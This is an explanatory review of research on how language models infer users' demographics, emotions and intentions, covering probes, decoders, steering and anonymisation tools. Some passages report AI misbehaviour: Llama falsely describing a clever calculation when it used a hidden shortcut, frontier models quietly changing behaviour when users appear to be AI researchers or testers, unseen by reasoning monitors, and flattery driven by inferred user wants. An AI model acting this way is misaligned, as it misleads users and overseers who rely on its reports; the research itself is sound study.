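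For jobs, the researchers compared the readings with American labour statistics on 50 occupations. The table gives rank correlations, which measure how similarly two lists order the same items.

| Model | Gender reading and share of women in the job | Class reading and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

Guessing someone's gender from their job can often be right if most people in that job are the same gender, as with plumbers, but a job with equal numbers of men and women gives no basis for a guess. Guesses based on tastes are less reliable. GPT-OSS ordered 92% of pairs of foods by gender in the same way as survey participants, but only 51% of pairs of clothes by social class, which is no better than chance.

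These associations probably come from the training text. OLMo's training data is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could sample passages that mention people in various jobs and sports. The share of women in the passages correlated with the probe's gender readings for OLMo, at 0.80 for jobs and 0.78 for sports. They did not retrain the model on different text, so the evidence is correlational.

It is unclear whether the probe detects the user's gender or just the idea of a woman, which the word "hairdresser" might evoke in any sentence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's training prompts also mention neighbours, which helps guard against this problem for explicit statements. In one validation prompt, a pregnant user describes how a poor Black man gave up his seat. But the prompts about jobs and tastes were all in the first person. Applying the probes to "my neighbour is a hairdresser" would show whether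 the word alone makes them classify the user as a woman.

### Age when the user changes

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small project, tested how quickly an age probe registers a change of user mid-conversation. The probe read the activations of Llama-3.2 3B and was trained on 600 of the role-played conversations from Chen's team. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 96 test conversations in which the user changes after two messages, for example from a child asking about pirate bears to an adult drafting a memo. The probe's prediction changed almost at once if the new user was announced, and usually after one or two turns if not.

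The probe immediately detected every change to an adolescent user, but this could partly reflect a bias toward predicting "adolescent". In one conversation where the user changed from a child to an adult, it kept predicting "adolescent" well after the change.

When asked for the user's age group, Llama answered "child" in most cases, whoever the user was. The post interprets this as knowledge that the model has but can't retrieve. But a classifier using word counts reaches 0.98 on these conversations, so a high probe score is weak evidence that the model has this knowledge. Steering towards the correct age group made the answers more accurate, but this is also hard to interpret, because choosing the correct direction already supplies the answer.

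### Whether the answers depend on these directions

Even a probe that passes every test above shows only that the activations contain the information. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's strongest evidence that this information affects answers is that GPT-5's career advice varied with the user's sport. In another experiment, GPT-OSS was given a first name as a stored memory and then recommended sports. It suggested dance and zumba about twice as often for female-sounding names, and taekwondo and powerlifting over twice as often for male-sounding ones.

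These results show that the cue affects the answer, but not whether it does so through an inferred gender. A model might connect ice hockey directly with engineering because the words occur in similar texts. Steering GPT-OSS along its gender direction while holding the sport constant would help show whether inferred gender changes the career advice. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did steer their models, but they asked questions close to the attribute itself, such as whether the user's first name was more likely to be Luna or Max.

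Chen and colleagues used more ordinary questions, 30 for each attribute, including how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered Llama-2-Chat in opposite directions, for instance towards a user with a college education and towards one with little schooling, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its direction. GPT-4 was right on 80 to 93% of questions with the reading probes and 93 to 100% with the control probes, compared with 50% for guessing. General damage to the model can't explain this, because both answers were steered equally strongly. In one case, the chatbot first listed direct flights to Hawaii, then said there were none after the researchers set the user's socio-economic status to low.

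The control probes predicted user attributes less accurately than the reading probes but steered the model better, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its direction affects the replies. Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the control probes were trained on activations the model was about to use for many different tasks.

When users had stated their group, Neplenbroek and colleagues could counter the stereotypes by steering the model towards that group. The stated group then had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, although steering too strongly made the model answer with only the group's name. For users who had stated nothing, steering towards "no information" worked badly, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. It seems easier to replace a model's inference about a user with another than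 to remove it.

### Conversations with real users

All the probes described so far were trained and tested on invented conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used real ones. Its main source was PRISM, a public dataset of 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants reported their own age, gender, education, religion and other attributes. They could discuss anything in 3,113 of the conversations, and in the rest they were told to choose something controversial or related to their values.

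First, the researchers gave each conversation to Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and asked it to pick one option for each attribute. The table gives micro-averaged F1, which here equals accuracy.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Majority baseline | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4% | 58.9% | 50.0% |
| Gender | 58.6% | 49.8% | 33.3% |
| Ethnicity | 68.4% | 73.2% | 25.0% |
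| Religion | 58.8% | 59.9% | 25.0% |
| Marital status | 58.3% | 59.3% | 25.0% |
| Age | 50.5% | 52.8% | 33.3% |
| Education | 33.0% | 59.7% | 33.3% |

Kimi beat the majority baseline only for gender and for English proficiency, which shows in the writing. It chose common groups too often and never guessed that anyone was 55 or older. Llama also failed with older users in the donated ChatGPT histories.

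The test may have understated Kimi's ability for two reasons. The researchers turned off its reasoning mode to save computing costs. The education prompt also listed "low", "middle" and "high" without defining them, while the scoring counted any university degree as high. Kimi often answered "middle", so some of its errors may come from a different definition of the levels.

The researchers also trained probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, using PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset. The latter contains 26,521 English conversations with 1,220 people in India and the United States. Three quarters of the conversations began with a prepared prompt, such as a request for cafés in Pondicherry. With all groups included, the best probes had a macro-F1 of about 0.4. When the researchers reduced each attribute to two equally large groups, the best probes reached about 0.7, compared with 0.5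 for random guessing. Many of these pairs were extremes, such as people aged 18 to 24 and those aged 55 or over, so the task was easier than profiling an ordinary user.

Nearly all the probes beat the random and majority baselines at some layer, so the activations contain some information about real users. But the scores are far below the 0.91 to 0.98 on role-played conversations. Holmov and colleagues' probes, trained on explicit statements, also did much worse on natural chats. The study doesn't compare the probes with word counts, so even the 0.7 might come from the wording alone. For example, people with limited English often make errors that a simple classifier could count.

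### How much the topic explains

If models infer so little about real users, demographic inference may not explain why their advice varies between users. To find the cause, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of each conversation. One question was what starting salary to request for a public relations job in Washington.

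Where demographic groups differed significantly, the recommended salaries of the two furthest apart differed by $342 on average and by $883 at most. Between individual conversations, the difference could reach $20,000. The researchers then compared pairs of PRISM users who did or did not share a topic and a demographic group. These are the average differences in the salaries that Gemma recommended:

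| | Same demographic group | Different demographic group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Two people from the same group who discuss the same topic differ by $1,483. A different topic adds between $173 and $194 to that difference, while a different group adds between $4 and $25. Topic clearly has more influence than group, but it explains only a small part of the variation here.

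Part of the reason is that PRISM's topics are broad. Its 22 clusters cover only 70% of the conversations. In the Community Alignment Dataset, each prepared opening prompt counts as a topic. There, a regression on topic, style, emotion and demographics explained 77.5% of the variance in Llama's salary recommendations, and topics were the strongest predictors. Conversations about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and those about tight budgets or looking for a job lowered it. The two results are compatible because an opening prompt is much more specific than an ordinary topic.

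Topics can also act as proxies for demographic groups. Younger PRISM users talk more often about looking for work, which partly explains why they receive slightly lower salary recommendations. But controlling for topic reduced the influence of the demographic attributes in the regressions by only about 15% on average. That average includes the Community Alignment Dataset, where many participants were randomly assigned their opening prompt, so their topics could reveal little about their demographics.

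The study compares the model's advice with users' actual demographics, which may differ from what the model infers about them. Suppose a student asks about a luxury hotel for a story she is writing, and the model infers that she is a wealthy traveller and recommends a high salary. The regression would attribute this to the topic, because her actual age, education and gender did not predict the advice, even though the model relied on a wrong inference about her. The results are therefore good evidence that real demographic differences have little effect on these answers, but weaker evidence that the models form no user model. Separating the effect of the topic from that of a user model would require measuring what the model infers about users in the same conversations.

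### Emotion, politics, personality and distress

Probes for user attributes mostly target demographics, for which labels are easy to get. Among the less visible attributes, politics has been tested most directly. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues trained probes to predict the political stance reported by participants in the Community Alignment Dataset. Some of these probes only had to separate left-leaning from right-leaning users. The political probes beat the baselines in some later layers, but none scored above about 0.7, the best result for any attribute. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti distinguish such probes from earlier ones that detect political ideology as a general concept, without showing whose ideology it is.

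The evidence on emotion is mixed. Soni and colleagues used linear models, effectively linear probes, to predict how essay writers rated their own feelings from a language model's activations. But those writers were describing their feelings or reacting to news articles, not talking to a chatbot. In the closest work on conversation, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's, and reuses both when the roles change. While Claude is writing, the second therefore represents the emotion Claude attributes to the user, which could differ from what the user actually feels.

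Most other emotion probes detect the emotion in a text, regardless of who wrote it. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) used 400,000 utterances and found that information about emotion appears in early layers, is strongest before the last layer and remains detectable hundreds of tokens later. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) points out that such results can depend on emotional keywords in the test material, the same problem Garg found with user attributes. It also found that early layers detect whether a text is emotional at all, while middle to late layers distinguish between eight emotions. A probe could therefore recognise that a user is upset without being able to tell anger from fear.

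No published probe seems to predict users' own personality scores from a chatbot's activations. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses labels for 406 fictional characters, which Llama 3.3 70B produced by filling in a Big Five questionnaire as each character. The paper acknowledges that answers from real people would be better. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) studies the personality that a model shows in its own replies. A probe for whether a chatbot is acting extraverted can't replace one for whether it has recognised that a user is extraverted.

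The same confusion is possible with distress. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) describes a probe that separates empathic from unempathic text with an AUC of 1.0, but it detects the model's own empathy. A model can recognise that a user is desperate and still reply coldly, or sound caring by default when the user is well. No published probe appears to test whether a model represents a real user's acute distress, and labels for one would be as hard to obtain as those for any other detector of people in crisis.

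## Decoders and interventions that test what the model believes about its user

A model's replies depend on what it believes about the user, even when that belief is wrong. Researchers who want to explain a chatbot's behaviour therefore use the model's belief as the label instead of the user's true attribute. This also eases the shortage of labels, because researchers can collect a model's beliefs about any number of users without giving them a questionnaire.

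What a model believes about its user is difficult to find out, so Choi and colleagues, of the research organisation Transluce, infer it from behaviour. For example, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, and the model gives the rate for the euro. If the same model answers "Paris" to a question about "the capital", and its answers switch to Japan when the user mentions the Shibuya Crossing instead, it is evidently acting on a guess about where the user lives.

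To measure such a revealed belief, the researchers add a follow-up question to the conversation, such as "What should I wear to my friend's wedding?", and sample several replies. GPT-4.1-mini then judges which value of the attribute each reply assumed. It chooses from a list that includes "none of the above", and the researchers shuffle the options to cancel out any preference for a position. The probability of a value a is an average:

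p(a) = average of P(judge chooses a) over all replies and option orders

If the judge gives "female" a probability of 0.9 for a reply that recommends a dress and 0.3 for one that mentions both dresses and suits, p(female) is the average, 0.6. The revealed belief is the value with the highest average.

### Training a decoder to answer questions about activations

Choi and colleagues used this measure to build a training set called SynthSys. They defined 80 attributes, from gender to how often someone exercises, with 3 to 20 values each. They generated system prompts (instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message) that reveal each value. They also generated user messages for each attribute that a chatbot can answer better if it knows the value. In one pair, the system prompt mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per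 day.

They then kept only the pairs in which the model's revealed belief matched the intended value and the model gave that value a probability at least 0.01 higher than it did without the system prompt. The second condition removes cases where the model only followed a default, such as assuming that everyone lives in the United States. For Llama 3.1 8B, 78,964 of 399,232 pairs (about 20%) passed, so even with the attribute in its instructions, the model usually gave a reply that didn't clearly depend on it.

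Choi and colleagues next use a method from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), which trained a language model to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Their decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers give the original model the system prompt and the user's message, and record its activations at the words of the message. They then give the decoder a row of question marks of the same length as the message, and replace its activations at those positions with the recorded ones. Finally, they ask the decoder a question, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and train it until its answer matches the revealed belief.

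The researchers left out the activations at the system prompt, where the attribute was stated, so the decoder had to rely on what the model had carried over into its processing of the user's message. They also kept six attributes, including gender and age group, out of one version's training. That version still generalised to attributes it hadn't been trained on, whereas a linear probe for gender can't answer questions about religion.

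### Gender in real conversations

The hardest test used PRISM, the dataset of real conversations with self-reported demographics. The clues there are subtle, so the follow-up question itself can determine the model's answer. When the researchers asked Llama to write a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the only requests they found that worked for gender were for a Wikipedia infobox about the user and for the user's obituary. They kept the conversations in which both gave the same gender, whether or not it was correct.

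The decoder matched users' self-reported gender in 61% of cases, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief in 73% of cases, better than a linear probe trained on the true gender of other PRISM users. This is consistent with the decoder reading the model's belief about a user's gender rather than the user's actual gender.

The 73% is hard to judge without knowing how many of the infoboxes and obituaries described a man. If 70% did, a program that always answered "male" would do almost as well. Requiring two requests to agree also removes conversations in which the model had no settled belief, so the figure applies to the clearer cases. The probe also had less information than the decoder, because it read only the last five tokens at one layer, while the decoder read the user's whole last message.

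For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers found no unbiased follow-up requests, so they could only compare its decoder with users' true gender. The decoder was right 47% of the time, but always guessing the more common gender would be right for about half of PRISM's users, so this result is no evidence that the larger model recognises gender in these conversations. Asking the model directly gave the right answer 26% of the time with open-ended questions and 6% with multiple-choice ones. Asking seems to become less useful as models improve.

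### Changing the model through its decoder

A decoder could predict a model's replies from information that has no influence on them. To test this, Choi and colleagues used the decoder to change the model's activations. For a user the model had inferred was in Switzerland, they wrote ten questions with answers that fit a user from Lebanon instead. They changed the activations in 20 small steps, each of which made the decoder more likely to give those answers. They then put the changed activations back into the model and checked whether its replies now fit a user from Lebanon.

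The result depended on which layers the decoder read. Two decoders read users' attributes about equally well, but they differed in how much they could change the model's replies. Changes made through the decoder that read every layer usually carried over to the replies. Changes made through the decoder that read only a middle layer altered that decoder's answers but barely affected the replies. A decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' more general questions was nearly perfect at reading one of the synthetic test sets but worse at controlling the replies.

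*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) reports the same gap between reading beliefs and controlling behavior in a model that bases its recommendations on its beliefs. The beliefs could still be decoded from the upper layers, but changing them there no longer changed the recommendation.

Choi and colleagues also tested the decoder on interventions made without it. They identified the neurons (single units in the network) that most influenced the model's answer about a user's country, finding 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they amplified these neurons, the model's answers shifted towards that country and the decoder's readings followed fairly closely, although the decoder had never been trained on such changes. This is better evidence than the reverse use of the decoder, which could exploit the decoder's own quirks.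 However, the users in this test gave strong, stereotyped clues, such as being unable to start the day without kimchi stew.

### Making the decoder's evidence visible

A decoder is also a language model, so it may guess what the model believes about a user instead of reading it from the activations. If asked the gender of someone who wants help with a wedding dress, it could answer "female" from general knowledge. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tries to make such guesses easier to spot by sending the activations through a narrow channel.

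An encoder compares each token's 4,096 activations with a dictionary of 32,768 directions, which the researchers call concepts, and keeps the 16 that match best:

a′ = W_emb × TopK(W_enc × a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations, W_enc and b score the concepts, TopK sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and W_emb turns the result back into a list the decoder can take as input. The encoder isn't given the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

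Training starts with ordinary, unlabeled web text. The encoder reads the activations for 16 tokens from the middle of a passage, and the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on SynthSys, with gender and age held out. After 36 million tokens of web text, the decoder answered questions on these two attributes about as well as a LatentQA decoder that received all the activations.

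The advantage is that a person can look up which concepts were active. In one example, the system prompt identifies the user as a woman, and she asks about brain fog. One of the relevant concepts was automatically described as words such as "her", "girl" and "she". For a male user who asks about hormones, the listed concepts are the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which represent a man less convincingly. The system prompt revealed the user's gender in both cases, so the examples don't show that the method can detect an inference from subtle clues.

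Another experiment suggests that decoders can reveal what a model doesn't report. Huang and colleagues asked Llama for very large prime numbers and included each answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked how it had found the number, Llama tended to describe a clever calculation. The decoders often revealed the shortcut, though the version limited to 16 concepts did so less often than the one without the limit. Researchers could check the decoders against a known right answer in this test, which they can't do for a model's beliefs about its user.

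### One vector for reading and writing

Holmov and colleagues presented Belief Self-Distillation in September 2026. The method trains one copy of a model to reproduce another copy's answers. The goal is to compress the model's beliefs about its user into a short list of numbers that researchers can read and write back into the model.

The researchers first asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user after each conversation. The questions covered 13 attributes, including gender, income, political orientation, trust in AI and emotional state (neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited). They treated the model's probabilities for the options as its belief, b, and averaged the results over different wordings and option orders.

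One copy of the model, the teacher, then reads the conversation. A read map A, which is a table of learned weights, compresses the teacher's activations at the last token into the user vector v:

v = A × h(teacher)

For Llama-3.1-8B, h has 4,096 numbers and v has 128. The other copy, the student, receives only a question about the user and never sees the conversation. A write map B adds the vector to its activations:

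h′(student) = h(student) + B × v

The student's answer probabilities, b̂, should now match the belief b. The loss measures how far apart they are:

loss = average of [sum over options of b × ln(b / b̂)]

Suppose the model assigns 80% probability to a user having gone to university and 20% to their not having gone. If the student assigns 50% to each, the loss is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the student also assigns 80% and 20%, the loss is 0. Training changes only A and B, so all the student's information about the user has to pass through the 128 numbers.

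The training data came from a pool of about 58,000 texts. About 27,000 were real conversations from WildChat, and the rest were adversarial prompts, which contain attribute values that are rare in ordinary chats. On new conversations, linear probes recovered Llama's multiple-choice answers from the 128 numbers with a macro-F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.70 from all 4,096 activations and 0.32 from random vectors.

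To write a belief into the model, the researchers took the difference between two groups' average user vectors, such as those for users the model considers female and male, and steered the model by adding that difference through B. They tested 86 pairs of values, with 50 conversations per pair. The flip rate is the share of the model's multiple-choice answers that changed as intended.

| Model | Steering with the user vector | Steering with raw activations | Random vector |
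|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

### What the flip rates measure

The 78% for Llama is impressive next to 21%, but the comparison isn't quite fair because B was trained to change answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, the same kind of question used to calculate the flip rate. Steering with raw activations involved no such training. Holmov and colleagues did show that the learned map matters, since replacing B with a random map of the same shape gave worse results for 85 of the 86 pairs in Llama. They also give examples of changes in free text, such as a story with a different protagonist, but these don't show how often such changes occur. They did measure one effect beyond the questions, finding that the intent a model infers in its user influences whether it refuses a request.

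Spill-over is the larger problem. Steering one attribute in Llama changed answers about the other 12 in 37% of cases on average, which is higher than raw steering's success rate on the attribute it targeted. Some of this may reflect sensible connections, because a user who seems poorer may also seem less likely to have a degree. But if steering income also changes the inferred education, mood and trust in AI, a cheaper travel recommendation might come from any of them. Reporting which other inferred attributes changed whenever a recommendation changed would help separate these explanations.

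The user vectors were also very similar to one another. Their average cosine similarity to the common centre was about 0.9 in each model, so roughly 81% (0.9²) of a typical vector's squared length is shared by all users and only about a fifth is specific to the user. Decoding the centre gives a default user who is male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned, though the models were confident only about the good intentions. This default would fit Llama's tendency to classify female ChatGPT users as men in the donated histories. It may also reflect WildChat's users, so other conversations could produce a different default.

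Holmov and colleagues' comparison with explicit cues matters for earlier work because a probe that learns from stated attributes may mostly detect the statement. For Llama, the macro-F1 of probes trained on statements such as "Hi! I don't have much money" fell from 0.99 on similar messages to 0.43 on natural conversations, where random guessing would score about 0.34. Their AUC also fell, from 1.00 to 0.66, so a badly placed cut-off between classes can't fully explain the drop. Probes trained on the model's own answers about natural conversations performed about equally well in both settings, with a macro-F1 of 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the explicit messages.

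### When the question creates the belief

A multiple-choice question about a user's politics forces the model to answer even if it had formed no belief about them while chatting. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for a model's beliefs about whether someone is testing it. A follow-up question lets the model combine clues that it had not combined when it wrote its reply, so the belief may exist only because of the question.

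Holmov and colleagues' own checks suggest that wording matters. Across their three models, on average 72 to 78% of the versions of a question gave the majority answer, so a different phrasing or order of options changed the model's apparent belief about a quarter of the time. Agreement was much higher for questions about the user's intent, at 92 to 95%. Asking the model to write an obituary has a similar weakness, because it is hard to write one without choosing a gender.

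A partial defence is that the 128-number vector comes from activations at the end of the conversation, before any question appears, and still predicts the later answers. The information was evidently available in advance. But after a conversation about football, the activations might encode "football", and the model might infer "male" only when a question asks for a gender. Comparing the vector with a text floor for the same answers would show how much the vector adds beyond topic and wording.

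Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, train one language model to describe a target model's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from that description. They train the pair to make the reconstruction more accurate. The first model isn't asked any questions, so if it mentions the user's nationality, a question can't have suggested it.

Researchers used the method to explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They later found training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but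 the responses had been left in the original language, which would have taught the model to look for a user's "real" language.

This is the clearest case so far of a wrong belief about a user in a large commercial model, with a visible effect and a plausible cause. But it comes from an unfinished version of the model with faulty training data, and the descriptions often include false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting themes that recur across many tokens more than any single statement.

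### From cue to belief to answer

Even if a model has a belief about its user, that belief may not be the reason for a particular answer. In a talk, Viegas (2024) asked whether chatbots have "a world model or a word model". A probe classifies someone who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce" as wealthy, but the probe may be responding to the car rather than the owner, and the chatbot might recommend an expensive hotel only because the words are associated.

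In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's beliefs about its user affect its answers. They used causal mediation analysis, which splits the path from cue to answer into two steps. They first measured how much the user attributes expressed in a conversation changed the probe's reading of the model. They then changed that reading directly by steering and measured the effect on replies to 120 requests. Steering had the same effects as stating the attribute in the prompt. As they gradually raised the model's estimate of the user's socio-economic status, the prices of the items it suggested also rose gradually.

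An invented example shows what the two steps can establish. Suppose that mentioning a Rolls-Royce raises the model's reading of wealth by 2 points, and that each point adds $30 to the price of a recommended hotel. If the effects simply add up, the route through the user model contributes

2 × $30 = $60

If mentioning the car raises the price by $100 in total, the remaining $40 comes from somewhere else, such as a direct link between the words. Showing that both steps exist proves that the effect can pass through the model's estimate of the user's wealth, but not that most of it does. A stricter test would mention the car while holding that estimate constant, and measure how much of the $100 increase remains.

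Chen and colleagues worked mainly with role-played users, but they also tested their gender probes, without further training, on comments by real Reddit users. The predictions matched self-reported gender 89.5% of the time. That is far better than probes usually do on real chats, perhaps because people reveal more about themselves on Reddit.

*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh et al., 2026) extends this kind of test from demographics to what a user wants at the moment. The researchers asked models to state their most likely assumptions about the person who wrote a message. When someone asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o assigned a probability of 0.5 to the person being annoyed at exclusive rules and 0.3 to the person looking for justification. In requests for personal advice, "seeking validation"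 was the most common two-word phrase in the models' assumptions. In ordinary WildChat messages, most of the common phrases concerned creative writing.

The researchers then had models score each user on nine dimensions, such as wanting emotional support or information, and trained probes to predict the scores from activations. Steering along most of these directions made replies more or less flattering, as expected, which supports a causal link between the model's assumptions about the user and its flattery. The exception was steering towards a user who wants objectivity, which was expected to reduce flattery but increased it. A direction that predicts a belief may therefore also contain something else that causes the change in flattery.

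Models' assumptions about what users want may often be wrong. In a separate survey, people wanted objective information more often when asking an AI a question than when asking another person the same question. Models that learned from conversations between people may therefore overestimate how often users want comfort. If flattery depends more on what a model thinks the user wants than on who the user is, such errors could help explain why a more accurate personality profile did not make replies more agreeable in the experiment with students' chat histories.

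### Adaptation that models do not mention

Most of these interventions involve open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the largest commercial models, outsiders can only compare behaviour. In *user awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues did this by changing who the user appeared to be. They worked mainly in Claude Code, a programming agent that includes the user's account email address in the text the model reads. They created 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

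Claude received the same tasks from each identity, all unrelated to the user. In one, Claude had to decide whether it would give a food voucher to a starving person who was not on the official list, and then state how confident it was that it would act that way. Its confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower on average with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users, and 5 points lower with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Claude also graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10 for the AI figures.

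A second model found a reference to the user's identity in Claude's visible reasoning in just 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). The researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out some references. But the shift in confidence remained when they turned reasoning off (1.1 points, compared with 1.3 with reasoning on), so it doesn't depend on written deliberation.

In a comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Some older models often mentioned who the user was in their reasoning traces, including GLM-4.6 (64% of traces) and Claude Opus 4.5 (30%). The latest GPT and Claude models tested did so in less than 3% of traces, although the differences in behaviour remained. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

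The effects are small, and the users' names or addresses were in the text, so the models had to recognise a person rather than infer a mood or a political leaning. References to the user became far more common when Zhong and colleagues stated openly in the prompt that an unknown user's job was to test Claude for misaligned behaviour, reaching 25% of responses for some identities. Turning reasoning off also weakened this effect much more than the smaller ones. Monitoring a model's reasoning may therefore catch reactions to facts that a user states openly, but miss reactions to what the model has worked out for itself.

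## Ways to restrict inference, and how well they work

Researchers have tried to restrict a model's inferences about its user by changing the text it reads, what it computes from that text and how it uses the result in a reply. Companies can also let users see and correct what a chatbot has inferred, and the law can limit what companies do with those inferences.

### Rewriting by a language model

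Removing names and open self-descriptions is not enough to prevent inference, as the donated chat histories showed. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) present a tool that also tries to remove implicit cues. In one of their examples, a commenter mentions walking over to see the "left shark thing" live after final exams. This refers to the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona. Software that searches for place names finds nothing to remove, but a language model can work out where the commenter lived.

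The tool uses one model as an attacker and another as an editor. The attacker tries to infer the writer's attributes and explains which clues it used. The editor then removes those clues or makes them more general, and the attacker tries again on the edited text. The two models repeat these steps until the attacker can't infer anything more or they reach a fixed number of rounds.

The main test used 426 real Reddit profiles. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked personal details. With GPT-4 as both attacker and editor, the new tool reduced accuracy to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. When GPT-4 edited without the attacker's feedback, accuracy after five rounds was about ten percentage points higher.

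In a separate test with 50 people, the rewritten texts scored 0.89 out of 1 for readability, compared with 0.38 for the Microsoft tool, and 0.73 for preserving meaning, compared with 0.47. The rewritten texts' score for meaning fell to 0.67 by the third round.

Broad facts were harder to hide than specific ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city in 1.3% of cases but the right country in 46.1%. Some correct guesses also need very little evidence. If someone discusses shades of lipstick, the attacker will still guess "female" from the subject even after the editor removes every statement that the writer is a woman.

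An attacker that always guesses will be right about half the time when an attribute has two equally common values. Yan and colleagues tested their own anonymiser on Llama 2. It reduced accuracy from 74% to 7% for location, but only from 79% to 53% for gender. Since 53% is close to chance, the rewritten text may have had little information about gender left, though Yan and colleagues see the result as a weakness of rewriting.

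### An anonymiser on the user's own device

To use a large commercial model as the editor, users must send it the very text they want to protect. This defeats the purpose if they are trying to keep information from the company that runs the model. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters to do the job on the user's own device. During training, an unchanging copy of the model attacked each rewrite, and the rewrite earned a privacy score:

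privacy = 0.7 × (1 − share of attributes guessed) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence)

The privacy score counts only the attacker's confident guesses. If the attacker names two of eight attributes with an average confidence of 0.8, the score is 0.7 × (1 − 2/8) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8), or about 0.59.

The score also counts wrong guesses. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalised only correct guesses, the editor learned to keep a clue and reword it just enough to mislead its own attacker. A stronger attacker, the recent Chinese model GLM-5, could still use the clue, so text that misleads one model may not mislead a later one.

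The table shows GLM-5's accuracy on synthetic comments, including a harder set whose clues depend more on context. GLM-5 also scored how much of the meaning remained, from 0 to 1.

| Version of the text | Accuracy, main set | Meaning, main set | Accuracy, hard set | Meaning, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Staab's method with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 | 45.4% | 0.68 |
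| GRASP, best overall balance | 26.0% | 0.61 | 37.9% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 | 33.2% | 0.36 |

GRASP hides more than the commercial model but loses much more of the meaning, partly because privacy made up 90% of its training reward and usefulness 10%. Even the most private version barely reduced the accuracy of guesses about income, from 56% to 54% on the main set. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh warn users not to treat the output as a guarantee of anonymity.

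Removing personal details from a message causes more trouble in a chat than on a forum, because the chatbot needs them to answer. Someone who asks which painkillers are safe while breastfeeding can't hide her sex and still get useful advice. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) criticises most existing methods for ignoring the purpose personal details serve in a message, and proposes removing only clues that the writer's purpose doesn't require. With this method, the chatbot could answer the painkiller question, but the message would still reveal the user's sex.

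### How well people rewrite their own messages

Users could also edit their own messages, but they would first have to notice what is revealing. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short synthetic comments, each chosen so that a model could infer one attribute from it. Participants recognised that attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%).

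The researchers then told participants the attribute and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Participants succeeded in 28% of cases. ChatGPT, given the same information and a single attempt, succeeded in 50%. Rescriber, a tool that detects personal details in prompts, succeeded in 24% when it replaced the details with placeholders and 12% when it made them more general. Rescriber's figures include only comments in which it detected a personal detail.

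One comment began "MBA felt right" and said that doors had then opened in the writer's career and personal life. One participant hid the exact qualification by changing "MBA" to "Getting my degree". Another removed the reference to a career but kept "MBA", so the edit didn't help.

To compare strategies, the researchers classified 124 of the rewrites, some of which combined several strategies.

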